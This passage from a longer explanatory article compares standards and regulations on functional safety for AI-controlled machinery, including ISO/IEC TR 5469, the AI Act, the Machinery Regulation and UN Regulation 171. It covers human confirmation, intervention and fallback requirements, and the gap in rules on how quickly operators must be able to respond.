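The standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on guidance that would apply across industries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes three ways AI can be involved with safety functions. AI can be part of the safety function, as when the mixer's camera triggers a stop. A safety function without AI can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as the hatch switch does if a language model sets the speed. Engineers can also use AI to design or develop a safety function, which may not itself contain AI.

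TR 5469 is a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a maker can't claim to comply with it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, should set some. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for the same three cases and says engineers should use them together with existing functional safety standards. The mixer's camera would therefore still have to reach the safety integrity level its task requires.

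DIN lists Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a project. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which gives example applications, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Makers who install safety functions based on machine learning before the requirements are final will have to justify their own methods, and two outside assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same safety camera.

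### Confirmation, intervention or fallback

The table compares the main texts on whether a person must approve an action, whether a person must be able to intervene, and what should happen if the AI system or the person fails.

| Text | Confirmation before action | Power to intervene | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Advised at set points where AI controls equipment | Advised | Ordinary automation or manual operation |
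| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Required | Halt in a safe state |
| Machinery Regulation | For starts and restarts, except in safe automatic operation | Required | Control faults must not create a hazard |
| UN Regulation 171 | For driver-confirmed manoeuvres | Required at any time | Warnings, then a complete stop |
| TR 5469 | No requirement | No requirement | Describes safety functions without AI |

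None of these texts requires a person to approve a protective stop. FMVSS 127 and South Africa's mining rules require vehicles to brake automatically when a collision threatens. The binding texts require human approval only for actions that can usually wait, such as a restart, a lane change or a decision based on a face match.

### Who specifies the response time

General oversight duties give people the power to intervene but don't specify how quickly they must be able to do so. An operator with a stop button in a distant control room can stop the mixer, but may not be able to do so before a worker reaches the blades. Article 14 arguably rules out such a design because it requires oversight to be effective, but a maker and an inspector could disagree about that until an accident happened.

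The usual reply is that sector standards supply the missing figures, and a general law could hardly do so. A one-second limit would be too long for some presses and far too strict for the Korean plant, where the air takes hours to warm up. ISO 13855 converts each machine's response time into a distance, and FMVSS 127 specifies the speeds at which cars must avoid a collision. Regulation 171 has a paragraph on how long a driver has to confirm a manoeuvre, and a draft described by GlobalAutoRegs would amend that paragraph.

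This reply works for automatic stops, where engineers can measure the response times of the sensor, controller and brake. It is weaker for human decisions, because they have no worst-case time to put into the ISO 13855 formula. The confirmation time in Regulation 171 applies to manoeuvres that can usually be delayed. Neither the standard nor the regulation specifies how quickly a remote assistant should respond to a driverless car, or how long a plant operator should have to veto a command.

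New standards may fill part of this gap. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, European standards bodies were still working on prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI in machinery were available. A useful standard could require makers to state how long operators have to answer before the hazard can cause harm, what share of operators answer correctly within that time when they aren't expecting a test, and what the machine does if nobody answers. It would not need to set one time limit for every machine.
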